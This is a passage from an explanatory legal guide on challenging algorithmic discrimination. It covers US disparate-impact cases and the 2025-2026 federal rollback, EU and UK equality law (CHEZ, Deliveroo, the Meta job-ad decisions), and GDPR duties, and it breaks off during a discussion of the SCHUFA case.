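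*Louis v. SafeRent Solutions* challenged a score that predicted how risky a tenant would be for a landlord. The score counted applicants' credit histories and debts unrelated to rent but left out housing vouchers, through which the government pays much of a low-income tenant's rent. The plaintiffs, Black and Hispanic voucher holders in Massachusetts, said this made them look less likely to pay than they were. The score did not match the landlord's purpose of collecting rent because it omitted the main source of that rent. In 2023 a federal judge let the central housing claims proceed, although SafeRent was not the landlord.

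SafeRent settled in 2024 for about $2.3 million without admitting fault. It agreed that for five years it would give landlords scores for voucher holders only if an independent organisation had validated the score for those applicants. The settlement set no precedent, and no court decided whether the score was justified.

Massachusetts's attorney general settled with the student lender Earnest in July 2025 for $2.5 million. Earnest's model for refinancing loans used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which her office said penalised Black and Hispanic applicants. Her office also objected to a rule that automatically refused applicants who were neither citizens nor green card holders, and said the company had failed to test its models for disparate impact. Earnest denied wrongdoing and agreed to introduce testing and oversight. Again there was no ruling, but the average default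 rate shows how an input can be relevant to the lender's aim and still count against a careful borrower because of how other people at the same college repaid.

### The federal retreat and the reasons for it

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of disparate-impact rules. That August the FDIC, a bank regulator, deleted disparate impact from its examination manual and said it would look only for disparate treatment, according to the Oklahoma Bankers Association's *Disparate impact deleted from FDIC exam manual* (2025). According to reports in September, the EEOC would end investigations based only on disparate impact. Rep. Bobby Scott's *Scott Condemns Rescission of Affirmative Action Guidance* criticises that move.

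The rules themselves changed most in credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. In April 2026 it removed the regulation's "effects test", on which disparate-impact claims relied. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* reports that the bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed. The rule, which took effect on 21 July, also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit and restricted lending programmes designed for disadvantaged groups.

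The Justice Department issued its opinion on Title VII on 9 June. Three days later it issued another, which concluded that the credit statute prohibits only intentional discrimination. On 7 August the FTC announced that it would no longer bring any disparate-impact claims. It had previously brought some against car dealers over what Black and Latino customers paid. *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reports that the FTC also dropped compliance obligations for three companies that had settled with it. Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement* lists HUD among the other agencies that had rejected disparate-impact theory or stepped back from it.

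The administration's main argument is that the threat of liability pushes organisations to discriminate. The Office of Legal Counsel cites *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which White firefighters in New Haven did better than others on a promotion exam. Rather than risk a disparate-impact suit by using the results, the city discarded them because of the candidates' race, and the Supreme Court held that this violated Title VII. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote separately that disparate-impact law might be unconstitutional, because the government may not require employers to discriminate by race when it may not do so itself.

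The FTC adds that the claim has no natural limit, because nearly every practice affects some groups more than others. It quotes the law professor Gail Heriot, who promised $10,000 to a charity chosen by anyone who could show her a job qualification that had mattered in a real case and had no disparate impact on any group, and who had not had to pay. The agency also objects that investigators often have to guess people's race from surnames and addresses, and that an accusation of racism does damage even when nobody meant to discriminate.

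Heriot's warning about the first step is fair, and guesses about race do contain errors. But the other two steps are meant to separate justified practices from unjustified ones. The administration replies that the necessity defence protects employers so poorly in practice that many act as though they did not have it.

According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, former EEOC leaders object that the Justice Department's constitutional argument relies on an opinion that no other justice joined and ignores how the majority in *Ricci* resolved the conflict. The majority let an employer take race-conscious action to avoid a disparate-impact suit only if it has strong evidence that it would lose the suit. The former leaders say the Supreme Court's decisions show that courts can enforce both parts of Title VII as written. They are right about the precedents for now, since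 the Court has never struck down the disparate-impact provision. But the *Ricci* majority declined to decide the constitutional question, so the administration may still win on it.

The administration's argument is stronger on credit than on employment, because Congress expressly included disparate impact in Title VII but not in the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B* explains that the CFPB found no language about effects in the Act and said the original regulation had relied solely on legislative history from 1976. However, some courts have accepted disparate-impact claims under the Act, and the campaign group Free Press maintains in *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice* that the Act empowers the FTC to bring them.

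Two lawsuits challenge the CFPB's rule. Housing groups and two consultancies that test lending models filed the first in Washington on 27 May 2026. The plaintiffs say in *NFHA et al v. CFPB et al* (National Fair Housing Alliance, 2026) that the consultancies have already lost work as lenders reorganise. They argue that the bureau failed to answer important comments and that its director, Russell Vought, does not lawfully hold the post. Mayer Brown (2026) describes two further arguments: that lenders and borrowers had relied on the old rule for decades, and that lenders would now need one set of compliance rules for mortgages and another for other loans.

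The National Urban League and an association of community developers filed the second suit in Massachusetts on 29 October. In *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a lawyer for the plaintiffs says that credit discrimination persists, sometimes in disguised forms in AI-based products. This is the critics' best point about algorithms, because when a lender's model does harm through a target that nobody examined, there is no intent for the borrower to prove, and a ban on intentional discrimination doesn't help.

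### What plaintiffs and states can still do

The Justice Department's opinion leaves Title VII unchanged, and workers can still sue over disparate impact, as Zheliabovskii (2026) points out in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*. An agency can stop bringing such cases, but opinions of this kind guide the executive branch and do not bind judges.

| Area | What federal agencies have given up | What remains |
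| --- | --- | --- |
| Jobs | Disparate-impact enforcement by the EEOC and the Justice Department | Private disparate-impact suits under Title VII and the age and disability laws; state law |
| Homes and mortgages | Much of HUD's support for the theory | Private disparate-impact suits under the Fair Housing Act; state law |
| Other credit | Disparate-impact enforcement by the CFPB, FTC and FDIC | Disparate-treatment claims; a disputed private claim over effects; state law |
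| Federally funded programmes, including many hospitals | The Justice Department's rules on unintentional effects under Title VI | Claims of intentional discrimination under Title VI |
| Consumer prices in general | The FTC's theory that discrimination is an unfair practice | Suits over intentional race discrimination in contracts; state law |

Federal protection against unintended discrimination has weakened most where people depended on an agency to act for them. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act forbids race discrimination in programmes that receive federal money, but since 2001 private plaintiffs have not been able to sue under it over unintended discriminatory effects. The Justice Department withdrew its own rules against such effects in December 2025. Consumers also depend on an agency under the FTC Act, which gives them no right to sue. Software that charges one ethnic group more because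 its members are less sensitive to price may therefore break no federal discrimination law, provided nobody intended the result and the product is not a home or a mortgage.

The rule matters most for credit cards, car loans, personal loans and some business lending, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026). Mortgage lenders are still subject to the Fair Housing Act. A borrower refused a car loan can ask a court to read the credit statute differently from the CFPB, since judges no longer have to defer to an agency's interpretation. But the lender could argue that it followed an official rule in good faith, which is a defence under the statute even if a court later overturns the rule.

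State laws are unaffected, and some states are strengthening theirs, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). The Earnest settlement shows that a state can take action against a lender over its model without federal help. Colorado and California have also made separate rules about automated decisions.

Workers must still file a charge with the EEOC before they can sue under Title VII, but if the agency closes the charge without examining the software, they have to obtain the evidence themselves. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) describes a different problem for employers, who must decide whether to keep testing for unintentional bias when the government objects to how such tests consider race. A company that stops testing will not know whether its model's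 target excludes a group, and may find out only when a private plaintiff's expert retrains the model.

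## Apply European equality law

Someone in the European Union who loses a job or a loan because of a badly chosen objective has to claim direct or indirect discrimination. The main rules are in EU directives, which each member state has to turn into national law. National courts decide the cases, and the Court of Justice of the European Union tells them how to interpret the directives. A claimant can shift the burden of proof to the organisation more easily than in the United States, and a court can reject a neutral rule even if no less harmful alternative would work as well. The weak point is that EU law gives some groups no protection outside work.

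### Check the ground and the field of life

A claim needs both a protected characteristic and a field of life in which a directive protects it.

| Characteristic | Work | Goods and services, including housing | State social security | Education |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Race or ethnic origin | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sex | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Religion or belief, disability, age, sexual orientation | Yes | No | No | No |

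Many member states fill some of these gaps in their own laws. Where they have not, a shop's pricing software can charge wheelchair users or older customers more without breaching any of the directives. PrivacyWeb's *Algoritmische discriminatie in Europa* points out that these gaps matter particularly for algorithms because sellers and lenders rely on them so much. The European Commission proposed a directive in 2008 to extend protection to these fields, but it never became law. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it intended to withdraw the proposal, which drew criticism, according to its *European equality law review* (2025).

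Race and ethnic origin have the widest protection, but the race directive does not cover differences of treatment based on nationality. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), a Danish lender asked a Danish citizen for extra proof of identity because his driving licence gave his birthplace as Bosnia and Herzegovina. The Court of Justice found neither direct nor indirect discrimination. It held that a country of birth does not by itself show someone's ethnic origin, and that the lender's rule did not single out any ethnic group because it applied to everyone born outside a list of European countries.

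An investigator who finds that a punctuality model excludes "people with an immigrant background" should therefore work out which ethnic groups it disadvantages. The citizenship field in the Dutch childcare model raises the same difficulty under EU law, although Dutch equality law lists nationality as a separate ground.

### Decide whether the discrimination is direct or indirect

Under the directives, an organisation discriminates directly if it treats someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic. It discriminates indirectly if an apparently neutral rule puts people with that characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Neither definition requires an intention to discriminate. Whether the discrimination is direct or indirect often decides the case, because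 an organisation generally cannot justify direct discrimination. There are narrow exceptions, such as for jobs that require a particular characteristic, and a wider one for age.

*Test-Achats* (2011) shows that accurate prediction does little to help a defendant when the protected characteristic itself is an input. A 2004 directive barred insurers from setting premiums by sex, but let member states make an exception where reliable statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. A Belgian consumer association challenged the exception. The Court did not dispute the statistics. It reasoned that men and women were comparable for insurance purposes under the directive, so an exception with no end date would defeat the directive's aim. It struck the exception down with effect from 21 December 2012.

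The Commission then advised insurers that they could still use a factor such as engine size if it affected risk in its own right, even though men tend to drive more powerful cars. The ruling therefore removed sex from the formula but did not settle how far insurers could use inputs that correlate with sex.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria AD v Komisia za zashtita ot diskriminatsia* (2015) is the leading judgment on the boundary between direct and indirect discrimination. An electricity company put its meters on pylons six to seven metres above the ground in mainly Roma districts of Bulgarian towns, but at 1.70 metres elsewhere. The company said it wanted to stop tampering and illegal connections. Anelia Nikolova, a grocer in one of these Roma districts, could not read her meter and believed the company was overcharging her. She was not Roma, but the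 Court held that she could rely on the race directive because she suffered the same treatment as her Roma neighbours.

Whether any discrimination was direct or indirect depended on the company's reason for the high meters. If it had introduced or kept them for reasons relating to the ethnic origin of most residents, it had discriminated directly, even though some residents were not Roma. If it had really acted on the district's record of tampering, the rule was apparently neutral, and the company had discriminated indirectly unless it could justify the practice. A fraud model that raises everyone's score in a district because of past fraud there works much as the meters did.

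### Build a presumption from facts

People who lose out seldom know why. Under the directives, they only have to establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination. The organisation must then prove that it did not discriminate.

In *CHEZ* the Court listed facts that could support a presumption of direct discrimination. The company used high meters only in districts known to be mainly Roma. It had said in other cases that Roma people did most of the tampering. When the Bulgarian court asked for evidence of the tampering, the company offered none and said the tampering was common knowledge. It had also imposed high meters on every resident of those districts for years, whether or not anyone had tampered with their meter. The Court added that judges must not let a defendant's refusal to disclose information defeat the directive's aims.

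The Court ruled on an opaque pay system in *Danfoss* (1989). A Danish manufacturer topped up basic wages according to criteria such as flexibility and training, and its staff could not tell how much each criterion had added. In a sample of its employees, men earned 6.85% more than women on average. The Court held that when a pay system is totally opaque and women earn less on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate. An employer that uses a hiring model nobody can explain is in a similar position.

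EU law has no equivalent of the four-fifths guideline. Claimants may use statistics but do not have to. The Court of Justice looks for a rule that affects people with the protected characteristic "in considerably greater proportions". The disadvantage need not be especially serious or obvious. In the example with 400 trainees, the gap between 30% and 18% would probably support a presumption of discrimination, though the national judge would decide.

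In practice, claimants can struggle to establish the presumption. The Council of Europe's *Legal protection against algorithmic discrimination*, the English edition of Xenidis's report, found that some national courts demand a lot of evidence before they shift the burden of proof. People may not know that an algorithm played a part in a decision, and they seldom see how it treated anyone else, so they have nobody to compare themselves with. A proposed directive on AI liability would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and presume a causal link in some cases, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025.

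Public equality bodies can make up for some of this. Finland's can compel public administrations to answer its questions, and some equality bodies can go to court without an individual victim. Member states had until June 2026 to adapt their laws to two new directives on equality bodies. The directives' preambles call for these bodies to have enough staff and technical resources to assess automated systems.

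### Justify the aim and the means

The justification test is well suited to examining an algorithm's objective because it separates an organisation's aim from the means of achieving it. The aim corresponds to the purpose, and the target variable, weights and threshold are the means. A company therefore cannot defend a target just by showing that its model predicts that target well. It must satisfy all four stages of the test, which the punctuality model can illustrate.

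1. Legitimate aim. The company must have a real need that has nothing to do with the protected characteristic. Reliable attendance qualifies, but the company should have evidence that lateness causes problems. In *CHEZ* the company had to prove that tampering had happened, how much of it there was and why the risk persisted after some 25 years.
2. Suitability. The rule must help to achieve the aim. If the company's aim is good work, it has to show that punctual trainees do better work.
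3. Necessity. No less harmful measure may be available that would also achieve the aim. When the investigator retrained the trainee model on graded work and held the number of places constant, the selection-rate ratio rose from 0.6 to 0.88. If good work is the aim, that result makes the punctuality target very hard to defend.
4. Balance. Even a necessary rule is unlawful if the harm it does is out of proportion to the aim.

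The last stage has no counterpart in Title VII. Suppose the company insists that its aim is punctuality itself. No other target picks out punctual people as well, so an American employer would probably win once it had shown that punctuality mattered to the job. A European judge would still have to weigh the benefit of fewer late arrivals against the harm to group B, where the model rejected 24 of the 60 good workers. Judges may give a private employer more leeway than they would give the supplier of an essential service, but the employer cannot avoid this weighing by defining its aim narrowly.

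In *CHEZ* the Court left the final decision to the Bulgarian judge but indicated that the meters would probably fail at this stage. The practice stigmatised a whole district and stopped people from checking their bills, although most residents had done nothing wrong and were not responsible for what others did. At the third stage, the judge also had to consider that other electricity companies had gone back to meters at normal height and used different methods against tampering. According to the Open Society Justice Initiative's *Nikolova v. CEZ Electricity*, the company agreed with a Bulgarian legal organisation to lower the meters before the national court ruled.

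The Court examined individual criteria even more closely in *Danfoss*. If "flexibility" meant adapting to changing hours and workplaces, it could disadvantage women, who did more of the household work, so the employer had to show that adaptability mattered for the employee's specific tasks. If "flexibility" meant the quality of someone's work, and women systematically scored lower, the Court concluded that the employer must have misapplied the criterion, because it was inconceivable that women's work was generally worse. This comes close to treating a large gap in a supervisor's ratings as evidence against the ratings. Most auditors would not go that far, since a gap in one firm could have other causes.

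### Cost and customers' wishes as reasons

The Court has repeatedly refused to accept the extra cost of equal treatment as a sufficient reason for discrimination, though a company that maximises profit will often want to rely on it. In *Dekker* (1990), a Dutch training centre rejected its preferred candidate because she was pregnant and its insurer would not cover her sick pay. Only women can be refused a job because of pregnancy, so this was direct sex discrimination, and the financial loss could not justify it. *Hill and Stapleton* (1998) concerned Irish civil servants, nearly all of them women, who were put on a lower point of the pay scale when they returned to full-time work after job-sharing. The Court held that an employer cannot justify indirect discrimination solely because avoiding it would cost more.

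A job ad may reach fewer women only because showing ads to women costs more. If a court presumes indirect discrimination, that price difference does not by itself justify the disparity. The advertiser or platform would need a further reason, such as keeping ads affordable for small employers, and would have to show that there is no fairer way to achieve this.

Customers' wishes are a similar excuse, often given for systems that learn from clicks. In *Feryn* (2008), a director of a Belgian firm that fitted garage doors said publicly that he would not hire immigrants because customers did not want them in their homes. The Court treated the statement itself as direct discrimination in recruitment, even though no rejected applicant had come forward. In *Bougnaoui* (2017), a French company dismissed a design engineer after a client objected to her headscarf. The Court held that a client's wish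 of this kind is not a genuine requirement of the job.

Customers' wishes can sometimes count. In *WABE* (2021), the Court accepted that a nursery's ban on visible religious symbols could meet a genuine need, including parents' wishes about who looks after their children, if the nursery applied the ban consistently. The Court was willing to consider a general policy of neutrality, whereas the customer objections in *Feryn* and *Bougnaoui* targeted particular groups.

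A 2023 Dutch decision applied equality law to preferences that an algorithm had learned. The dating app Breeze shows its users only a few profiles a day, chosen partly by how likely two people are to like each other. According to *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025), the company suspected that most of its users were light-skinned and preferred people like themselves, and that its software was therefore showing dark-skinned users less often. It asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the Dutch equality body, what it could do.

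The Institute answered that users may choose dates by whatever preferences they have, but a company offering a service may not pass on the effect of those preferences without a justification. Breeze had offered none, so it had to prevent the disadvantage. Breeze supplied all the facts, and neither it nor the Institute cited research to support them. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius nevertheless consider the assumption about users' preferences plausible, citing American research on online dating and a study that found the same pattern in Europe. The Institute did not rule on whether Breeze could have justified an objective of maximising matches, which would have been the harder question.

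### Deliveroo: the reason for an absence

In Italy, the delivery company Deliveroo used to rank its riders and let the highest-ranked book their shifts first. On Mondays the top group could book from 11 a.m., while the others had to wait until 3 p.m. or 5 p.m., when the best slots were often gone. The ranking depended on how often riders worked the busiest evening shifts and how reliably they turned up for shifts they had booked. Riders could cancel without a penalty up to 24 hours beforehand, but a later cancellation or a missed shift lowered their score.

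Three trade unions sued, and on 31 December 2020 a court in Bologna found indirect discrimination. The software treated a rider who stayed away on a whim the same as one who was on strike, ill or caring for a child. The unions based their claim on personal beliefs, a protected ground that Italian courts have extended to trade union activity. Strikers were at a particular disadvantage because a strike means withdrawing from work at short notice.

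Deliveroo objected that the unions had not identified a single rider whom the system had harmed. The court replied that a potential disadvantage was enough, because the definition covers rules that "would put" people at a disadvantage. It also rejected the idea that the software could not take account of why riders were absent. Deliveroo already corrected the scores of riders who had had an accident at work or been unable to log in because of a technical fault, so it had chosen to ignore other reasons. The court ordered the company to pay the unions €50,000 and publicise the decision. Deliveroo had dropped the booking system shortly before.

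Wanting reliable riders was legitimate, but the target was flawed because it counted every absence as unreliability. A company could correct the target and still seek reliable riders. The same reasoning would apply to a layoff tool that counted medical leave as poor performance.

### The Dutch and French decisions on Meta's job ads

On 18 February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta's Irish subsidiary had indirectly discriminated by sex in showing job ads to Facebook users in the Netherlands. Global Witness and the Dutch women's rights group Bureau Clara Wichmann had brought the case, relying on Global Witness's experiments. In those experiments, receptionist ads went almost entirely to women and 96% of the people who saw the mechanic ads were men, according to *Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann file discrimination complaint against Meta*, a statement from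 the complainants' lawyers, Prakken d'Oliveira.

Meta was not the employer, so the Institute first had to identify another area of equality law that applied to it. According to Prakken d'Oliveira's summary of the opinion, displaying job ads on Facebook is a service, and its provider must treat the sexes equally. The experiments were enough for a presumption of indirect discrimination, which Meta failed to rebut. The Institute also held that Meta has a duty of care to monitor whether its algorithm promotes stereotypes and to neutralise the effect if it does. Meta had not shown that it met this duty.

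According to MediaLaws, Meta acknowledged that data on users' gender could be part of the algorithm and did not refute the argument that this could reinforce stereotypes. The experiments could not show how much of the gap came from predicted clicks, rival bids or the mix of people online. The complainants did not have to separate these causes because, once discrimination was presumed, that task fell to Meta, which has the auction records.

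The discrimination may also have been direct. In the Breeze case, the Institute ruled out direct discrimination because the software had no data on ethnicity. If Facebook's software had data on gender and used it to decide who saw an ad, a claimant could argue that it treated users differently because of their sex.

The Institute's opinions are advisory, so Meta did not have to comply. Some years before this case, the Institute (College voor de Rechten van de Mens) itself opposed making them binding, arguing that companies would then bring more lawyers and rely on formalities, which would hurt complainants, who often come without a lawyer. That concern makes sense when a worker complains about a small firm, but it applies less to Meta, which can afford as many lawyers as it likes and has less reason to care about an adverse opinion. After the decision, the complainants said they were considering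 their next steps and were willing to help Meta build a fairer system.

On 10 October 2025, the French Defender of Rights, an independent public watchdog, also found that the system indirectly discriminated based on sex. It recommended that Meta Ireland and Facebook France make job ads non-discriminatory and gave them three months to report what they had done. Meta replied, "We disagree with this decision and are assessing our options," according to LexisNexis' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*. The Dutch Institute had made its finding eight months earlier, though the complainants thought the French decision was the first by a European regulator to find that a social media algorithm discriminated by gender.

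The Defender can publicise a company's refusal to follow a recommendation but cannot fine the company. Anyone who wants compensation from Meta or a binding order against it still has to persuade a court, which could take either decision into account.

Employers may share the blame when a platform's algorithm discriminates. *Recruiter of computer?*, a Dutch leaflet about recruitment software from the College voor de Rechten van de Mens, says that employers are responsible if an algorithm they use leads to unlawful discrimination.

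### Can a proxy amount to direct discrimination?

*Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth, 2023) argues that an algorithm can discriminate directly even if it never receives a protected characteristic. Most lawyers have assumed that such an algorithm can discriminate only indirectly. If the paper is right, some developers would lose the chance to justify their systems.

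They rely on two existing kinds of direct discrimination. In one, a rule uses a criterion that is in effect the protected characteristic. In the British case *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council let people of pension age swim free. The pension age was then 60 for women and 65 for men, so a 61-year-old man had to pay while his wife, also 61, did not. The House of Lords found direct sex discrimination, even though the council meant only to help pensioners. Software could find such a substitute by itself, perhaps by combining inputs that look harmless individually.

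In the other kind of direct discrimination, a person's conscious or unconscious prejudice influences a decision. Adams-Prassl and colleagues argue that a model can learn this prejudice from past decisions, so an organisation should not be able to turn direct discrimination into indirect discrimination by automating the decisions.

Amazon's recruiting tool, which marked down graduates of women's colleges, is a strong candidate for the first kind. In *Dekker*, the Court found direct discrimination because only women can be refused a job for being pregnant, even though most women who apply for a job are not pregnant. That reasoning counts against any objection from Amazon that most women never attended a women's college.

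Critics have a good textual argument for treating most proxies as indirect discrimination. In *CHEZ*, the Court of Justice defined an apparently neutral criterion as one that is different from the protected characteristic and "not equivalent" to it. A postcode or a long commute is plainly not equivalent to ethnicity. The Court said that a rule based on district could be direct discrimination, but only if the company had chosen or kept it for reasons relating to ethnic origin. A model has no reasons in this sense, and its developers' reasons may have had nothing to do with ethnicity.

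Hidden combinations of inputs are harder to classify. In Isley and colleagues' experiment, the text of applications revealed gender almost perfectly, but a model that can infer gender does not necessarily use it. An investigator would have to show that the part of the score that tracks gender also changes the decisions. Even then, nobody has settled how accurately a proxy must predict sex to be treated as equivalent to it. If the threshold were 95%, a developer whose proxy was 94% accurate could still offer a justification that would be unavailable one percentage point higher.

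A strict rule would also prohibit some defensible systems. Engine size might become unlawful as an insurance factor if it tracked sex closely enough, even though powerful cars may cost more to insure whoever drives them. Adams-Prassl and colleagues could answer that their argument covers only exact substitutes and inherited prejudice. That narrower argument is persuasive, but under it the typical bad target would still be indirect discrimination. The punctuality model, for example, also rejects people outside the disadvantaged group who live far away, and the employer chose the target because it dislikes lateness.

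### How the UK Equality Act compares

Britain kept its Equality Act 2010 after leaving the EU, and the Act defines direct and indirect discrimination in nearly the same way as EU law. A defendant may justify indirect discrimination, but usually not direct discrimination, as "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim". Since January 2024, someone in Ms Nikolova's position, who suffers the same disadvantage as a protected group but doesn't share its protected characteristic, can claim indirect discrimination under the Act.

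The British Act covers more than the directives require. Its definition of race includes nationality, and it protects disabled people, older adults and religious and sexual minorities when they buy goods or deal with public bodies, though it has exceptions, including one for age in financial services. If pricing software charged a wheelchair user more because she had few alternatives, she could therefore bring a claim in Britain that the EU directives do not provide.

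Disabled people also have a claim that is particularly useful for challenging a badly chosen target. Under section 15, an organisation may not treat someone unfavourably because of something arising from a disability unless it can justify the treatment. If a model marks down a worker for sick leave arising from her disability, she does not have to compare herself with anyone or produce statistics about a group. The organisation has a defence if it did not know about the disability and could not reasonably have known, which may help employers whose software rejects people before anyone reads their applications.

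*Essop v Home Office* (2017) helps claimants who cannot explain what a system is doing. Home Office staff had to pass a test before they could seek promotion. Older and ethnic minority candidates passed at less than half the rate of others, and nobody knew why. The Supreme Court held that the candidates had to show that the test put their group at a disadvantage, but not why it did. By the same logic, a claimant should be able to challenge a model without working out which input caused the disadvantage.

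British courts are a little more receptive to financial arguments. In *Heskett v Secretary of State for Justice* (2020), the Court of Appeal accepted that an employer's need to live within its means can be a legitimate aim, though saving money alone is still not enough. The distinction is subtle, and any organisation with a budget could try to rely on it.

Public bodies in Britain must also consider equality before anyone complains. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached this duty by using facial recognition without trying to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept details of its training data confidential, and the court did not accept that as an excuse.

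### People whom the law leaves out

The directives and the Equality Act have closed lists of protected grounds, and neither list includes poverty. This is a serious omission for systems that governments use on people who need benefits. In France, 15 organisations have asked the highest administrative court to stop the family benefits agency from using a risk score to choose whom to investigate for fraud. The Council of Europe reports that the score had discriminatory effects on women and people living in poverty. The women can rely on sex, which EU law recognises as a protected ground. The organisations also asked the French court to refer questions to the Court of Justice, which could then consider direct and indirect discrimination by an algorithm.

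Human rights law has longer lists of protected grounds. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids discrimination on "any ground such as" those it names, which include social origin and property, but it binds member states only when they are implementing EU law. The European Convention on Human Rights ends its list with "other status", but its main anti-discrimination article applies only in connection with another Convention right, such as respect for private life. A separate protocol removes that condition only for countries that have ratified it. None of these instruments gives a customer a straightforward claim against a private company over its prices.

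Discrimination based on a combination of characteristics can also escape European equality law. Suppose a model recommends 25% of Black women and of White men, and 35% of Black men and of White women, with equal numbers in each group. The overall rate is then 30% for men and for women, and for Black and for White applicants, yet Black women are recommended less often than Black men or White women. In *Parris* (2016), the Court of Justice held that age and sexual orientation combined could not establish discrimination when neither ground did so alone. A gay lecturer's pension scheme had paid benefits to a surviving partner only if the couple had formalised their relationship before he turned 60, which Irish law had not allowed him to do.

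Software can sort people into groups that have no connection with any ground listed in equality law. Suppose a car insurer charges people more if their house number includes a letter, because its model links such numbers to more claims. If these people are no more likely than others to belong to a protected group, equality law does not help them. Zuiderveen Borgesius warns that such distinctions can still be unfair, for instance when they reinforce social inequality, and suggests that some sectors need their own rules. An open-ended list of grounds might let a court consider the insurer's rule, but customers would first have to discover that they were paying more because of their house number.

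## Apply European data protection law and the AI Act

Data protection law gives the car insurer's customers a way to find out. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since May 2018, covers nearly every use of information about an identifiable person, whatever groups that person belongs to. People can invoke it without calculating a selection-rate ratio or finding a better-treated person for comparison. National regulators can investigate without a complaint, order an organisation to stop using data in a certain way, and fine it up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

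This lets regulators act early. The Dutch data protection authority objected to the tax authority's use of nationality in itself. In Italy, seven months after the Bologna court ruled against Deliveroo's booking system, the data protection authority fined the company €2.5 million, partly because it had not properly told riders how its software assigned orders and shifts. Unlike the court, the authority did not have to decide whether strikers were at a disadvantage.

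### Duties that bear on the objective

Most GDPR duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. This is usually the deployer, though a developer that makes these choices can be a controller too.

| Duty | GDPR article | What an investigator should ask |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specified purpose | 5(1)(b) | What did the organisation tell people it would use their data for, and does the target serve that purpose? |
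| Lawful basis | 6 | Which legal ground does it rely on, and does that ground require this use of the data? |
| Fairness | 5(1)(a) | Does the system harm people in ways they could not expect or the organisation cannot justify? |
| Data minimisation | 5(1)(c) | Does the purpose require every input? |
| Limits on sensitive data | 9 | Do the inputs reveal health, ethnicity, religion or another sensitive fact? |
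| Impact assessment | 35 | Did the organisation assess the risks before it started? |
| Information and access | 13–15 | What has it told the people it scores? |
| Solely automated decisions | 22 | Does a person really decide? |

An organisation has to specify its purpose by the time it collects the data. European regulators advised in 2013, under an older directive with the same rule, that "improving users' experience" is too vague, and "finding good employees" may be too. If a lender tells applicants that it uses their data to assess whether they can repay, but its model predicts how much profit they will bring in, it is using the data for a purpose it has not declared. An investigator who has written out the model's target beside the organisation's description already has most of the evidence for this argument.

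The GDPR lists six legal grounds for using personal data. A company that relies on one of these, its "legitimate interests", must need the data for a lawful interest, and people's rights must not outweigh that interest. In a 2024 case about a Dutch tennis association that had sold its members' details to sponsors, the Court of Justice accepted that a purely commercial interest can qualify. Seeking profit is therefore not a breach in itself, and a challenge must address whether the company needs the data and whose interests weigh more.

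*Mousse* (2025) illustrates that argument. A French association complained that the state railway's online ticket seller made every customer choose between "Monsieur" and "Madame". The Court held that the company did not need this information to sell a ticket. Customers' rights could also override the company's interest in addressing them personally, particularly where there was a risk of discrimination based on gender identity. The association did not have to show that anyone had paid more or lost a seat.

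Article 9 bans the use of sensitive data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Sensitive data includes ethnic origin, health, religion, sexual orientation and trade union membership, but not sex, age or nationality. In 2022 the Court held that the ban also covers data from which someone can deduce a sensitive fact. For example, the name of an official's partner can reveal the official's sexual orientation.

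A claimant could therefore argue that a strong proxy feature falls under the ban. It is unclear how far this argument extends. A partner's name reveals something about one individual, while a postcode only makes it more likely that a resident belongs to a certain ethnic group. If that were enough, the ban would cover almost all data. The ban also makes it harder to test a system for disparities, which is why the EU's AI Act has an exception for detecting and correcting bias.

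The impact assessment is the closest thing in the GDPR to a written defence of an objective. An organisation must carry one out before it starts to evaluate people systematically by computer and base significant decisions on the results. It must describe the purposes of the processing, explain why the processing is necessary and proportionate, and assess the risks to people's rights, including the risk of discrimination. But the organisation writes the assessment itself, does not have to publish it, and has no explicit duty to compare its target with another one. An investigator should check when the organisation wrote the assessment, because it probably had little influence on the choice of target if the team had already settled on one.

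### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing an online loan application can be such a decision. This right does not apply if the organisation needs the automated decision to enter into or carry out a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on the contract or on consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

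Before 2023, companies could argue that Article 22 did not apply when one firm produced the score and another made the decision. In *SCHUFA* (2023), a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA for her data, it told her the score and outlined its general scoring method, but kept the inputs and their weights secret. It also said that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

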